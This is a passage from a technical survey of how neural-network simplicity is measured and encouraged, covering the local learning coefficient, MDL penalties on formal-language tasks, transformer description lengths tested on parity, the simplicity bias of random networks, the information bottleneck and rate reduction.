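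Even without a penalty, training may favour low rank over low norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a matrix written as a product of two others, W = W₂W₁, finds the solution with the lowest nuclear norm if it starts close to zero and takes small steps. Arora and colleagues conjectured instead that no norm could describe what training finds. Razin and Cohen settled the question in favour of Arora's group with an example in which, with probability at least one half over the random start, every norm grows without limit as the loss falls to zero, while effective rank falls towards 1.

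The proof relies on the determinant, wv − pq, where v is the current estimate of the known 0, and p and q are the estimates of the two known 1s. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes the determinant's sign, so if it starts positive, wv must stay larger than pq. As training fits the data, p and q approach 1 and v approaches 0, so w must grow to keep wv above pq. Once v is 0.01, w must be about 100 or more. Experiments with ordinary gradient descent on products of two or more matrices showed the same growth.

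A standard L2 penalty has the opposite effect. For any matrix W, the nuclear norm is the minimum of half the summed squared entries of W₁ and W₂, taken over all pairs whose product is W. Weight decay on the two factors therefore favours w near 0, whereas training without it can send w towards infinity. Adding weight decay can thus replace one kind of simplicity with another.

The theorem covers linear networks, whose layers only multiply matrices. Razin and Cohen also found a drift towards low rank in experiments on tensor factorisation, which corresponds to one type of non-linear network. They hypothesise that rank may be key to generalisation in deep learning more widely.

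### Counting the ways to be nearly right

The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids the rescaling problem by measuring how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks, instead of how large it is. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a minimum and consider a ball of weights around it. Within the ball, V(ε) is the volume of weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. For small ε,

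V(ε) ≈ c × ε^ℓ

where c is a constant and ℓ is the LLC. (In some cases, there is also a factor that changes only with the logarithm of ε.) Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^−ℓ, so it takes ℓ more bits to specify a point in the good region. A low LLC means that extra accuracy costs few bits.

In a classical model the loss is shaped like a bowl. The bowl's width at height ε is proportional to √ε in each direction, so with d parameters its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and the LLC is d/2. For the loss w₁² + w₂² the LLC is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ is free to vary and the LLC is 1/2, so a redundant parameter adds nothing to the LLC. Lau and colleagues also give the example w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC at the origin is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance ε by a factor of 16 requires four more bits for w₁² + w₂² and one more bit for w₁²w₂⁴.

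Unlike a parameter count, the LLC also depends on the data. Suppose a model with two parameters, a and b, predicts ab²x from an input x. If the true relationship is 6x, the best weights form a smooth curve and the LLC is 1/2 at every point on it. If x has no effect, the loss is proportional to a²b⁴, and the LLC at the origin is 1/4. The classical formula would give 1 in both cases.

Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes to how one writes down the weights leave the LLC unchanged. The ReLU unit, for example, has an LLC of 1/2 whether its weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3. The drawback is that the LLC ignores the constant c, which contains the information about curvature. Take a bowl, w₁² + w₂², and a steep valley, 10,000w₁², both for weights between −1 and 1. The bowl is far flatter by its curvature, but its LLC is 1 and the valley's is 1/2. At a tolerance of 0.01, the bowl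 has about eight times the valley's volume, but at one millionth, the valley has about thirteen times the bowl's. Flatness is therefore the better guide here when weights are rounded coarsely, and the LLC is better when precision is fine.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect the LLC to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They construct a two-part code that gives shorter descriptions to hypotheses that occupy a larger volume of weights, so the network's architecture serves as the description language. They prove that this code needs about ℓ log₂ n bits beyond those needed for the unavoidable noise in n examples, where ℓ is the learning coefficient of the true distribution. The classical formula has d/2 in place of ℓ, which gave the earlier figure of 7.8 million bits for a million parameters and 50,000 labels. A learning coefficient of 1,000 would reduce that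 to about 15,600 bits.

The same trade-off between complexity and fit can then occur within one network. Suppose a reward model could settle on either the length rule, with an invented LLC of 10, or the correctness rule, with an invented LLC of 100. With the error rates used earlier, the length rule would have the shorter total description length up to about 2,600 comparisons, after which the correctness rule would.

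The proof holds as n grows without limit, and it assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent their distribution exactly. Text fits neither assumption well. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that the underlying theory is exact for Bayesian learning, which weights every parameter setting by how well it explains the data, but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent.

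Exact LLC values are also hard to derive. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds for most networks with a single hidden layer. For larger networks, researchers estimate the LLC by taking noisy gradient steps around the trained solution and measuring how much the average loss rises. In tests by Lau and colleagues, these estimates were accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known. On ResNet18, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy. Most of these networks had a training loss near zero, so training loss alone could not distinguish them.

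### Compressing the Pythia models

If the LLC measures description length, networks with a higher LLC should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used snapshots of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, taken between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable.

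For each snapshot, they rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values, choosing the range that did the least damage. They then found the fewest values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A snapshot that needs more values is less compressible. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed increased linearly with the estimated LLC (R² ≥ 0.98 for each model).

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fits leave out some snapshots and each line follows one model through training. Both the LLC and the required number of levels mostly rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted the number of levels against the training step instead of the LLC. Any other quantity that rose steadily during training might also have fitted well. A stronger test would compare models at the same stage of training that differ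 in how much they have memorised.

Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models agreed less closely:

| Change to the model | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the best range | Linear over much of training |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, worse linear fits |
| Dropping small singular values | Mostly as expected, but level late in training for the largest model |
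| Noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
| Noise of the same size on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads | Curves too irregular to compare |

Adding noise of the same size to every weight tests ordinary flatness, and the result depends on the scale of the weights. Urdshals and colleagues think changes in that scale during training probably explain the irregular result. Dropping small singular values tests whether the matrices are close to low rank. So on these models, flatness and effective rank followed the LLC less closely than rounding did.

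The estimates are also too small, in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. The paper's approximate formula for the bits needed per weight is ℓ/d × log₂(1/ε). For an LLC (ℓ) of 500, 6.9 billion parameters (d) and a tolerance (ε) of 0.5, it gives less than one ten-millionth of a bit, which is far too little to store a working model. The formula omits constants and applies to small tolerances, and 0.5 is not small for a language model. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic for large networks and sensitive to the estimator's settings, so they compare values only within one model, with the same settings throughout.

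Estimating the LLC once for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip. That is too slow to repeat at every training step, so for now the LLC can help compare finished models or snapshots but cannot serve as a training penalty at that scale.

### Predicting performance on new data

Researchers have also judged these measures by whether they predict which of several trained networks will do best on new data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks (a type used for images) with systematically varied settings and tested more than 40 measures on them. Some measures looked promising, but others failed in surprising ways.

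A year later, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticised the use of averages in that comparison. A measure that is right about nine kinds of change to a network and always wrong about a tenth can still score 90% on average, which hides the failure. The study examined 24 measures in 1.6 million rankings on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one setting. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of settings.

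Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether the path norm stays stable when performance does. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. It is one of the stronger candidates because it doesn't change under the rescaling in the ReLU example, where the product is 6 for both pairs. They trained ResNet-50, a larger image network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With one optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and moved up and down. Reducing the second optimiser's learning rate tenfold raised the path norm above 100,000. The test error was nearly the same in all three setups.

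The path norm also kept changing after the networks classified every training image correctly, rising or falling depending on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis prove that if a network's outputs do not depend on the overall scale of its weights, one can choose a training schedule that enormously increases the weights without changing the predictions at any step. Any measure based on the raw size of the weights grows with them.

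A measure can be stable and still fail to track differences in error. Measures based on the number of parameters were stable in the tests, but a parameter count is the same whether a network has learned the true labels or memorised random ones. A measure from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a network's error by how far its weights have moved from a prior, was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm. But its values were nearly identical for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on the three datasets differed clearly.

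Some researchers object that a good measure should react to the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis accept this when the optimiser changes the predictions. They criticise measures that change by orders of magnitude when the predictions and test error barely change.

The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce a function that fits the training labels. If one random network in 2³⁰ does so, the labels take 30 bits to encode in a code based on random networks. A bound built on this probability ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error as data increased. But they have to estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates an extremely wide network and leaves out any features that a real network learns during training. Because the measure depends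 only on the architecture and the data, not the trained weights, a designer cannot use it to judge which of two trained networks with the same architecture is simpler.

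## Does training find the solution with the shortest description?

When training with a simplicity penalty doesn't produce a short description, the cause may be the penalty or the optimiser. Researchers have looked for both problems on small tasks by comparing trained networks with perfect ones they already had.

### Hiding information in a small weight

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes the fraction code for weights that Abudy and colleagues also use. The code stores each weight as a sign bit, a numerator and a denominator. It writes each whole number as a run of ones, one for each binary digit, followed by a zero and then the digits. So 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 1110101, and 2 becomes 11010. The weight 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits, 1/10 also takes 13, and 1,117/50,000 takes 57.

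Unlike L1 and L2 penalties, the fraction code counts the information stored in the digits of a small weight. One weight can hold a list of bits if the i-th bit contributes 3/4ⁱ when it is 1 and 1/4ⁱ when it is 0. For example, the list 1, 0, 1 gives 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. The weight stays below 1 however long the list is, so its L1 and L2 penalties are smaller than those of a weight of exactly 1, which holds no list. The fraction code uses 7 bits for 1 and 29 bits for 55/64, and each further bit on the list adds 8.

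Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never find such a weight. But training can overfit more mildly, by tuning weights very finely to match the accidental frequencies of one sample. The fraction code penalises that precision too.

### Six languages with known solutions

Abudy and colleagues tested which penalties would make a search keep a perfect network it already had. The networks predicted the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. In one language, each string has some a's followed by equally many b's, and another language adds equally many c's. Dyck-1 contains strings of correctly nested brackets of one type, and Dyck-2 uses two types. The fifth language contains nested additions such as ((1+1)+1), and the sixth contains simple English sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". Some of these languages only require counting, but Dyck-2 and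 the additions need a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first.

For each language, they had a recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time. Each network's predicted probabilities matched the true ones. They built the networks for the additions and English by hand and found the other four through evolutionary searches.

In the main experiment, they put one copy of the perfect network among random ones and ran a genetic algorithm. It repeatedly picked two networks and replaced the one with the worse score by a mutated copy of the other. Mutations could change weights, connections and units. The score was the loss on 500 training strings plus an MDL, L1 or L2 penalty. A fourth version had no penalty but limited networks to three times the code length of the perfect one. The table shows how far the test loss of each winning network was from the theoretical optimum:

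| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a's, b's, then c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Additions | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL came closest to the optimum on every language. The exact sizes of many gaps from the optimum are less meaningful, because 11 of the 12 networks selected under L1 and L2, as well as the MDL network for English, gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur. This makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced the zeros with 10⁻¹⁰ to get finite figures.

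Changing λ would not have made the perfect starting network win in most cases. On four of the six languages, the L1 winner had both a lower training loss and a lower L1 penalty than the starting network, and the same was true of L2. For strings of a's and b's, for example, the sum of squared weights fell from 15 to 2.92 while the training loss fell from 1,532 to 1,515 bits. The optimiser had lowered the objective as intended, so the fault lay in the surrogate. On Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, the winners had larger penalties than the starting network but fit the sample more closely. A stronger penalty would have reversed those rankings. On Dyck-1, an L1 penalty with λ above about 3 would have put the perfect network ahead of that winner, though some other flawed network might then have won.

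MDL did not always keep a perfect solution either. On Dyck-2, it cut the network from 579 bits to 327 but increased the training loss by about 9 bits. When Abudy and colleagues repeated the search with the architecture fixed, MDL found a perfect version with 490 bits. If the difference in loss stayed at 9 bits per 500 strings, that version would need about 9,300 training strings to have the shorter total description. On English, the selected network had less than half the bits of the starting network and fitted the training strings just as well. Its mistake would have increased the loss only if the training set had included strings that exposed it. The paper's claim that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations is therefore too strong for these two languages.

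Holding the architecture fixed also improved the results for L1 and L2 on the simpler languages. L2's gap on strings of a's and b's shrank from 11.4% to 0.1%, so most of that gap had come from changes to the network's structure. On Dyck-2 the L2 gap was still 11.2%, and on English it grew to 39.3%.

A last experiment, which had to leave out MDL, used gradient descent on the three languages that had a perfect network with differentiable parts. Starting from the perfect weights, training with L1 or L2 gave a worse test loss than training with no penalty. On Dyck-1, the gap was 0.8% at the start and rose to 5.0% under L1, 4.4% under L2 and 1.0% without a penalty. The training loss also rose in five of the six penalised runs, which suggests that the penalties favoured smaller weights over a better fit, and not that the networks were memorising the sample.

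The code lengths in that experiment are harder to interpret. Without a penalty, the code length of the weights for strings of a's and b's rose from 274 bits to 5,524, although the sum of their absolute values only rose from 56.9 to 57.9. The fraction code uses 7 bits for a weight of 1 but 43 bits for a weight of 1.003. If rounding 1.003 back to 1 would barely change the predictions, we can infer little from the extra bits about the function the network computes.

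### From random weights

Training keeps a solution more easily than it finds one. Lan and colleagues built an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells, that keeps an exact count of a's minus b's. They then trained LSTMs of the same size from random weights in 3,360 configurations. The best one was trained on strings with up to 21 a's. It handled strings with up to 72 a's correctly but failed at 73 because its count drifted. Its accuracy on strings with up to 1,500 a's was 77.3%.

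To count exactly, an LSTM has to hold its internal gates almost fully open or closed, and the hand-built network does this with weights of 127 or more. A weight of 127 adds 16,129 to an L2 penalty but takes only 19 bits as a fraction. Lan and colleagues searched for the lowest penalised loss in the neighbourhood of each network:

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
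|---|---|---|
| Loss + L1 (λ = 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss + L2 (λ = 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Before any penalty was added, the two networks had almost the same loss. A network trained without early stopping had a slightly lower loss than the hand-built one and much smaller weights, so the hand-built network would score worse under L1 or L2 at any value of λ. The MDL result should be read more cautiously, because Lan and colleagues converted trained weights to fractions with denominators of up to 1,000, which gives some weights long codes even where a rounder number might work.

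Abudy and colleagues could not search the whole loss surface, so there may be other perfect networks with smaller weights, or flawed networks with shorter codes. They used one random seed for each condition, and their tasks were tiny, yet each genetic search ran for up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores. At least one of their starting networks came from a search that had itself minimised description length, which gave the MDL penalty an advantage.

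### A description length for transformers

Shaw and colleagues looked for a description length that gradient descent could minimise and that depended less on an arbitrary choice of prior. They started from universal two-part codes. A two-part code is universal if, on every dataset, its shortest total exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant. The model class must be able to compute every computable function, and for each function f, some setting of the weights that computes f must have a code of about K(f) bits. Up to a constant, the shortest total is then

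min over f of [ K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f) ]

where X stands for the inputs and Y for the labels.

No single transformer can meet the first condition, because it has a fixed number of layers and reads a limited amount of text. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of increasingly large transformers. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if each transformer compresses any dataset as well, up to a constant, as the best program that runs within some limit on time and memory. These limits grow with the transformer.

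The proof that such codes exist uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Extra tokens in front of the input hold the program, one bit per token. The remaining weights act as an interpreter, and successive layers carry out the program's steps. The code can then describe the weights for a program of |z| bits in |z| bits.

This code gives all other settings of the weights zero probability, so gradient descent cannot use it. The practical version is a variational code whose prior is a Gaussian mixture, a distribution with several peaks. Training adjusts the peaks along with the weights. Groups of weights share a mixture, so weights take fewer bits to describe if they gather around a few values. In the proof, each program bit is a weight of −1 or +1, which takes 1 bit to describe under a prior with two equal, narrow peaks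 at those values. Unused program tokens add no bits because their distribution can stay equal to the prior. All layers use the same weights, so a longer computation does not need a longer description. The whole expression is differentiable and keeps the guarantee.

The paper also calculates how much longer the description gets with simpler methods. Rounding the weights, sharing them between layers and choosing how many program tokens to use gives a bound of |z| + log₂ R plus a constant, where |z| is the program's length in bits and R is the maximum number of tokens. For a 100-bit program and a million tokens, that is 120 bits plus the constant. With a single Gaussian over the weights, as in weight decay, each program bit adds more than one bit to the description. If the code must also describe every token, used or not, the bound grows in proportion to R. If layers don't share weights, it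 also grows with the number of layers. Weight decay on a large fixed network can therefore be a poor stand-in for program length, even in theory.

### The parity test

The guarantee concerns the minimum of the objective. To see whether training gets there, Shaw and colleagues used parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. They trained on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 digits and tested on strings of 21 to 40. A short program can solve the task by going through the string and flipping a stored bit at every 1. They compiled this program into the weights of a 42-layer transformer and compared it with training from random weights:

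| Start | Objective | Bits for weights | Bits for training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Gaussian mixture | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Manual | Gaussian mixture | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training string correctly. Guessing would get about half of the longer strings right, so the penalty barely helped from a random start. The manual solution's total description length was about 3,200 times shorter, so the optimiser missed a far better solution by the objective's own standard. Sending the 100,000 labels without a model would take about 100,000 bits, so the randomly started network did not compress them at all. Replacing Adam, the usual optimiser, with plain stochastic gradient descent reduced the weights to 2.4 million bits, but the network no longer fitted the training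 labels and got 49.6% on longer strings.

The compiled program does not simulate a Turing machine or use the program tokens. The experiment therefore tests the Gaussian-mixture penalty on a small problem, where the theorem's constants may still matter.

Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a much smaller network, with 16 hidden units, that only had to copy four bits. A manual solution needed 98.7 bits in total. Training from random weights reached 337 bits at best, and the largest penalty coefficient they tried left accuracy at 54%. The manual solution uses only the weights 20, 0 and −10, so under a prior with narrow peaks, each weight can be described by identifying its peak. During training, the prior collapsed into a single broad peak, so exact weights took more bits to describe. They call this "one potential culprit", and they observed it only in the small network. It may happen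 because random initial weights are spread out smoothly, so a single peak describes them well and puts little pressure on them to separate into groups.

The effect of missing the minimum depends on whether the shortfall grows with the data. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) study a learner that repeatedly picks a model and predicts the next symbol in a sequence. They assume the true source is among the candidate models. If the learner's score always stays within C bits of the minimum, for some fixed C, and λ is at least 1, its total expected squared error over an endless sequence is finite. But the bound on that error contains the factor 2^(C/λ), so at λ = 1 it doubles with each extra bit of shortfall. A shortfall of 10 bits multiplies the bound by 1,024, and one of 2.8 million bits makes it useless in practice.

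No such guarantee holds at any λ if the shortfall is proportional to the total. For the correctness rule, whose total was 200 + 0.081n bits for n comparisons, a tolerance of 1% allows 10 extra bits at 10,000 comparisons and 812 at a million. A slightly wrong rule can stay within that tolerance forever. With λ below 1, even a fixed shortfall can lead to infinite total error, because the learner may pick models that memorise the sequence so far. These are worst-case results for sequence prediction, and a particular optimiser may do better.

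### Simplicity without a penalty

One explanation for why large networks generalise even without a penalty starts with the functions that they compute before training, when their weights are random. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of seven yes/no inputs. If random weights made all of them equally likely, "always no" would turn up about once in 3 × 10³⁸ draws. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, finds instead that the probability of a function f is at most about

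P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f))

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a depends on the network.

The value of a matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a = 1, the lower probability of each function cancels this growth. If a = 0.9 and the probabilities are near the limit, the functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20 bits. Mingard lowered a by increasing the spread of the initial weights, and the resulting networks generalised poorly.

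Training could inherit this preference. If we drew random networks until one fitted the training labels, that network would more often be simple than complicated. Mingard reports that stochastic optimisers approximate this selection in wide networks, though the approximation fails when networks learn new features. The claim is also the title of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which Mingard wrote with Henry Rees, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis.

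However, this preference need not match program length. Mingard proves that a simplified type of network corresponds exactly to logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of "and" conditions with "or" between them. Random weights strongly favour functions with short formulas, and functions that need long ones are not learnable. Parity has a short program, but for 20 inputs its formula needs 524,288 conditions, one for every string with an odd number of 1s. Mingard treats parity as a special case that generalises badly. Transformers differ from these simplified networks, but a similar mismatch might explain why ordinary training did so poorly in Shaw and colleagues' test. The link that Yang and colleagues found between regret and generalisation also doesn't show that training finds short programs, because their code gives short descriptions to whatever weights the training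 procedure tends to produce.

The preference also depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured the functions of random networks by the frequencies they contain, the order of the polynomials that describe them, and how well their outputs compress. It found that the bias towards simplicity comes from common components: ReLU units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales activations). ReLU networks keep the bias whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Other activation functions can weaken it, and one way of parameterising a network removes it. This fits Mingard's result on the spread of initial weights, at least for tanh networks, whose units level off for large inputs. The thesis also proves that infinitely deep tanh networks with a large enough spread have no preference among functions.

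### What an explicit penalty could add

A penalty can strengthen a preference that the architecture already has. In Mingard's simplified networks, the smallest weights that compute a function correspond to its shortest formula. Weight decay therefore penalises longer formulas, and it improved generalisation significantly. Abudy and colleagues' recurrent networks lack this correspondence, which may be why the same kind of penalty did harm there. Before relying on an easily computed surrogate, a designer could check whether it tracks the intended measure in the chosen architecture.

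A description-length penalty can also shorten an existing solution. With MDL, the genetic search reduced the hand-built network for additions from 967 bits to 431 with no loss of accuracy on the test strings. Abudy and colleagues suggest that smaller networks of this kind may be easier to analyse.

The larger hope is that parsimony objectives will find functions, such as parity, that have short programs but that ordinary training misses. Finding them requires a better optimiser as well as a better penalty. Shaw and colleagues propose training methods that keep the prior from collapsing, or other codes with the same guarantee. Their analysis also gives some support to searching over short prompts of ordinary tokens, since such a prompt can serve as the program while the other weights stay fixed.

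A stronger preference for simplicity is not always better. *Neural Redshift* found that weakening an architecture's built-in bias towards simple functions can help networks learn complex ones, such as modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), and can make them rely less on shortcuts. A penalty that favours the same functions as the architecture would work against both benefits.

Unlike the networks in these experiments, reward models usually start from a trained language model. If that model can already check a mathematics answer, the correctness rule may be much closer to the starting weights than the parity program was to random weights. A description-length penalty might then be more likely to find the rule, but neither Abudy and colleagues nor Shaw and colleagues tested penalties on pretrained networks.

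## What makes a learned representation simple?

A pretrained language model that can check a mathematics answer represents whether the answer is correct somewhere in its activations. Those activations can be simple in at least four senses. They may keep few bits of information about the input, occupy little volume in activation space, be mostly zero (a sparse code), or allow a simple decoder to read out whether the answer is correct. These senses can conflict, and none of them measures the complexity of the network that produces the activations.

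### Keeping few bits about the input

The mutual information I(X; Z) is the average number of bits that knowing the representation Z saves in describing the input X. Suppose a reward model's input is one of 1,024 equally likely pairs of answers, so specifying the pair takes 10 bits. If Z records only which answer is correct, and each is correct half the time, specifying the pair given Z takes 9 bits, so I(X; Z) is 1 bit. If Z also records which answer is longer, and each is longer half the time regardless of which is correct, I(X; Z) is 2 bits.

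The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, prefers the 1-bit representation when correctness is the target Y. In the form that Li and colleagues give, training minimises

E[ −log p(Y | Z) ] + β I(X; Z)

where p(Y | Z) is the probability that a decoder gives to the right target and β is the price of each bit kept. Researchers have also applied this objective to reward models.

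I(X; Z) is hard to compute because it depends on q(Z), the distribution of the representation over all inputs. The variational version replaces q(Z) with a fixed distribution p(Z), usually a standard Gaussian. The encoder adds noise, so each input x gives a distribution q(Z | x) instead of a single point. Then

I(X; Z) = E[ KL(q(Z | x) ‖ p(Z)) ] − KL(q(Z) ‖ p(Z)) ≤ E[ KL(q(Z | x) ‖ p(Z)) ]

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Gradient descent can minimise the right-hand side, but the bound can be loose. Suppose an input has two equally likely values, and the encoder outputs −1 or 1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two output distributions barely overlap, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but the bound is 3.3 bits. If the standard deviation falls to 0.01, the mutual information stays at 1 bit but the bound rises to 6.6 bits.

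### When the measurement decides the answer

Mutual information is hard to use as a measure of simplicity for most trained networks because they add no noise when they run. If a unit outputs twice its input, the output reveals every digit of the input, and a real number has infinitely many digits. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that for networks with tanh, sigmoid or leaky-ReLU units, I(X; Z) is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If there are instead n equally likely inputs, I(X; Z) is log₂ n whatever the weights, because distinct inputs produce distinct activations, however close together. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) concludes that the bottleneck objective is ill-posed for such networks. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) points out that a computer can only represent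 finitely many inputs, which keeps the information finite. That finite value is still constant, so it can't distinguish one network from another.

Researchers usually get around this by sorting activations into bins and measuring the information in the bin numbers. The result then depends on the bins. Suppose four equally likely inputs, −3, −2, 2 and 3, pass through one weight and one unit, and the bins have a width of 0.1:

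| Weight | Tanh outputs | Binned information | ReLU outputs | Binned information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.291, −0.197, 0.197, 0.291 | 2 bits | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.5 bits |
| 1 | −0.995, −0.964, 0.964, 0.995 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 1.5 bits |

The tanh unit's four outputs stay distinct as the weight grows, so its true information about the input is 2 bits in both rows. The measured information falls by half because tanh levels off near −1 and 1, which pushes pairs of outputs into the same bin. ReLU doesn't level off for positive inputs. With bins of width 1, the ReLU unit's measured information would even rise, from 0 bits to 1.5.

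This effect was central to a long dispute. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the hidden layers of tanh networks first gain information about the target, in a fitting phase, and then lose information about the input, in a compression phase. They linked compression to better generalisation. The finding was surprising because, as *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) notes, the training loss contained no compression term. Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU units and usually saw no compression phase. They attributed the original result to binning and to units whose outputs level off, and also found that networks could generalise without compressing.

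Saxe's group had also relied mainly on bins. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), they set the top of the range at the largest activation from the whole of training. With a fixed number of bins, a few large activations late in training make every bin wider, including those used for the early measurements. In response, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used estimators that adapt to the activations, and reported compression in networks whose units do not level off. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), written from Tishby's side, also cites a study that saw compression in a convolutional ReLU network on handwritten digits, and another in which ReLU networks compressed only when trained with weight decay.

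Lorenzen and colleagues studied quantised networks, whose activations can take only a limited set of values. This let them compute the information exactly, without choosing bins. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) reports their conclusion that compression occurs consistently only in the output layer. Together, these results rule out compression as a universal phase of training, but it may still occur in particular networks. They also do not show that generalisation requires compression.

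The dispute matters less for the variational objective, because the encoder's noise is part of the model and makes the information finite. But if a designer switches that noise off after training, the network's information is again infinite or constant.

### Occupying little volume

Binned information mostly measures how tightly activations cluster compared with the width of a bin. The coding rate measures something similar openly. It estimates how many bits it takes to state a representation to within a chosen error ε. If you cover the region that contains the representations with balls of radius ε and number the balls, stating a point takes log₂ of the number of balls. For N representations with d coordinates each, written as the columns of a matrix Z, Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, use the estimate

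R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + (d / Nε²) ZᵀZ )

where I is the identity matrix. The formula treats the points as a Gaussian cloud around the origin, and the determinant grows with the cloud's volume.

A low coding rate alone is a poor goal, because a network could reach it by mapping every input to the same point. Yu and colleagues instead maximise the rate reduction,

ΔR = R(Z) − Σ (Nₖ/N) R(Zₖ)

where Zₖ contains the Nₖ representations of class k. All the representations together should fill a large volume, while each class should fill a small one.

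Suppose there are four inputs, two from class A and two from class B, with two coordinates each, and ε² = 0.5. Then d/(Nε²) is 1, so the rate is ½ log₂ det(I + ZᵀZ). For a single class, the factor d/(Nₖε²) is 2 because Nₖ is 2.

| Class A | Class B | Rate of the whole | Average rate of the classes | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) twice | (0, 1) twice | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.42 |
| (1, 0) twice | (1, 0) twice | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
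| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| (1, 0) twice | (−1, 0) twice | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |

The top row has the highest ΔR because its classes lie at right angles. In the next two rows, the classes coincide and cannot be told apart. The last row shows that ΔR can be zero even when the class is easy to read from the representation. The sign of the first coordinate identifies the class perfectly, but both classes lie on the same line through the origin, and ΔR only distinguishes lines and planes through the origin.

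ΔR also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every coordinate in the top row by 10 raises ΔR from 0.42 to 3.33 without separating the classes any better, so Yu and colleagues fix the length of the features during training.

Rate reduction and the information bottleneck can rank the same two representations in opposite orders. Suppose there are two equally common classes and four coordinates, with features of length 1 and ε² again at 0.5. One encoder maps each class to a single point, with the two points at right angles. Another spreads each class evenly around a circle, with the circles in planes at right angles. Rate reduction ranks the circles higher, with a ΔR of 0.85 against 0.74 for the points. The bottleneck ranks the points higher, because a position on the circle adds information about the input but none about the class. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if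 ε is small enough and there are enough coordinates, the representation with the highest ΔR puts the classes at right angles and gives each as many dimensions as it is allowed. They want this variety because features that only identify the class may be useless for other tasks.

*Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) claims that rate reduction is a special case of the bottleneck as β goes to infinity. But the paper first adds an auxiliary function to the bottleneck objective, so its claim doesn't resolve the conflict between the two original objectives.

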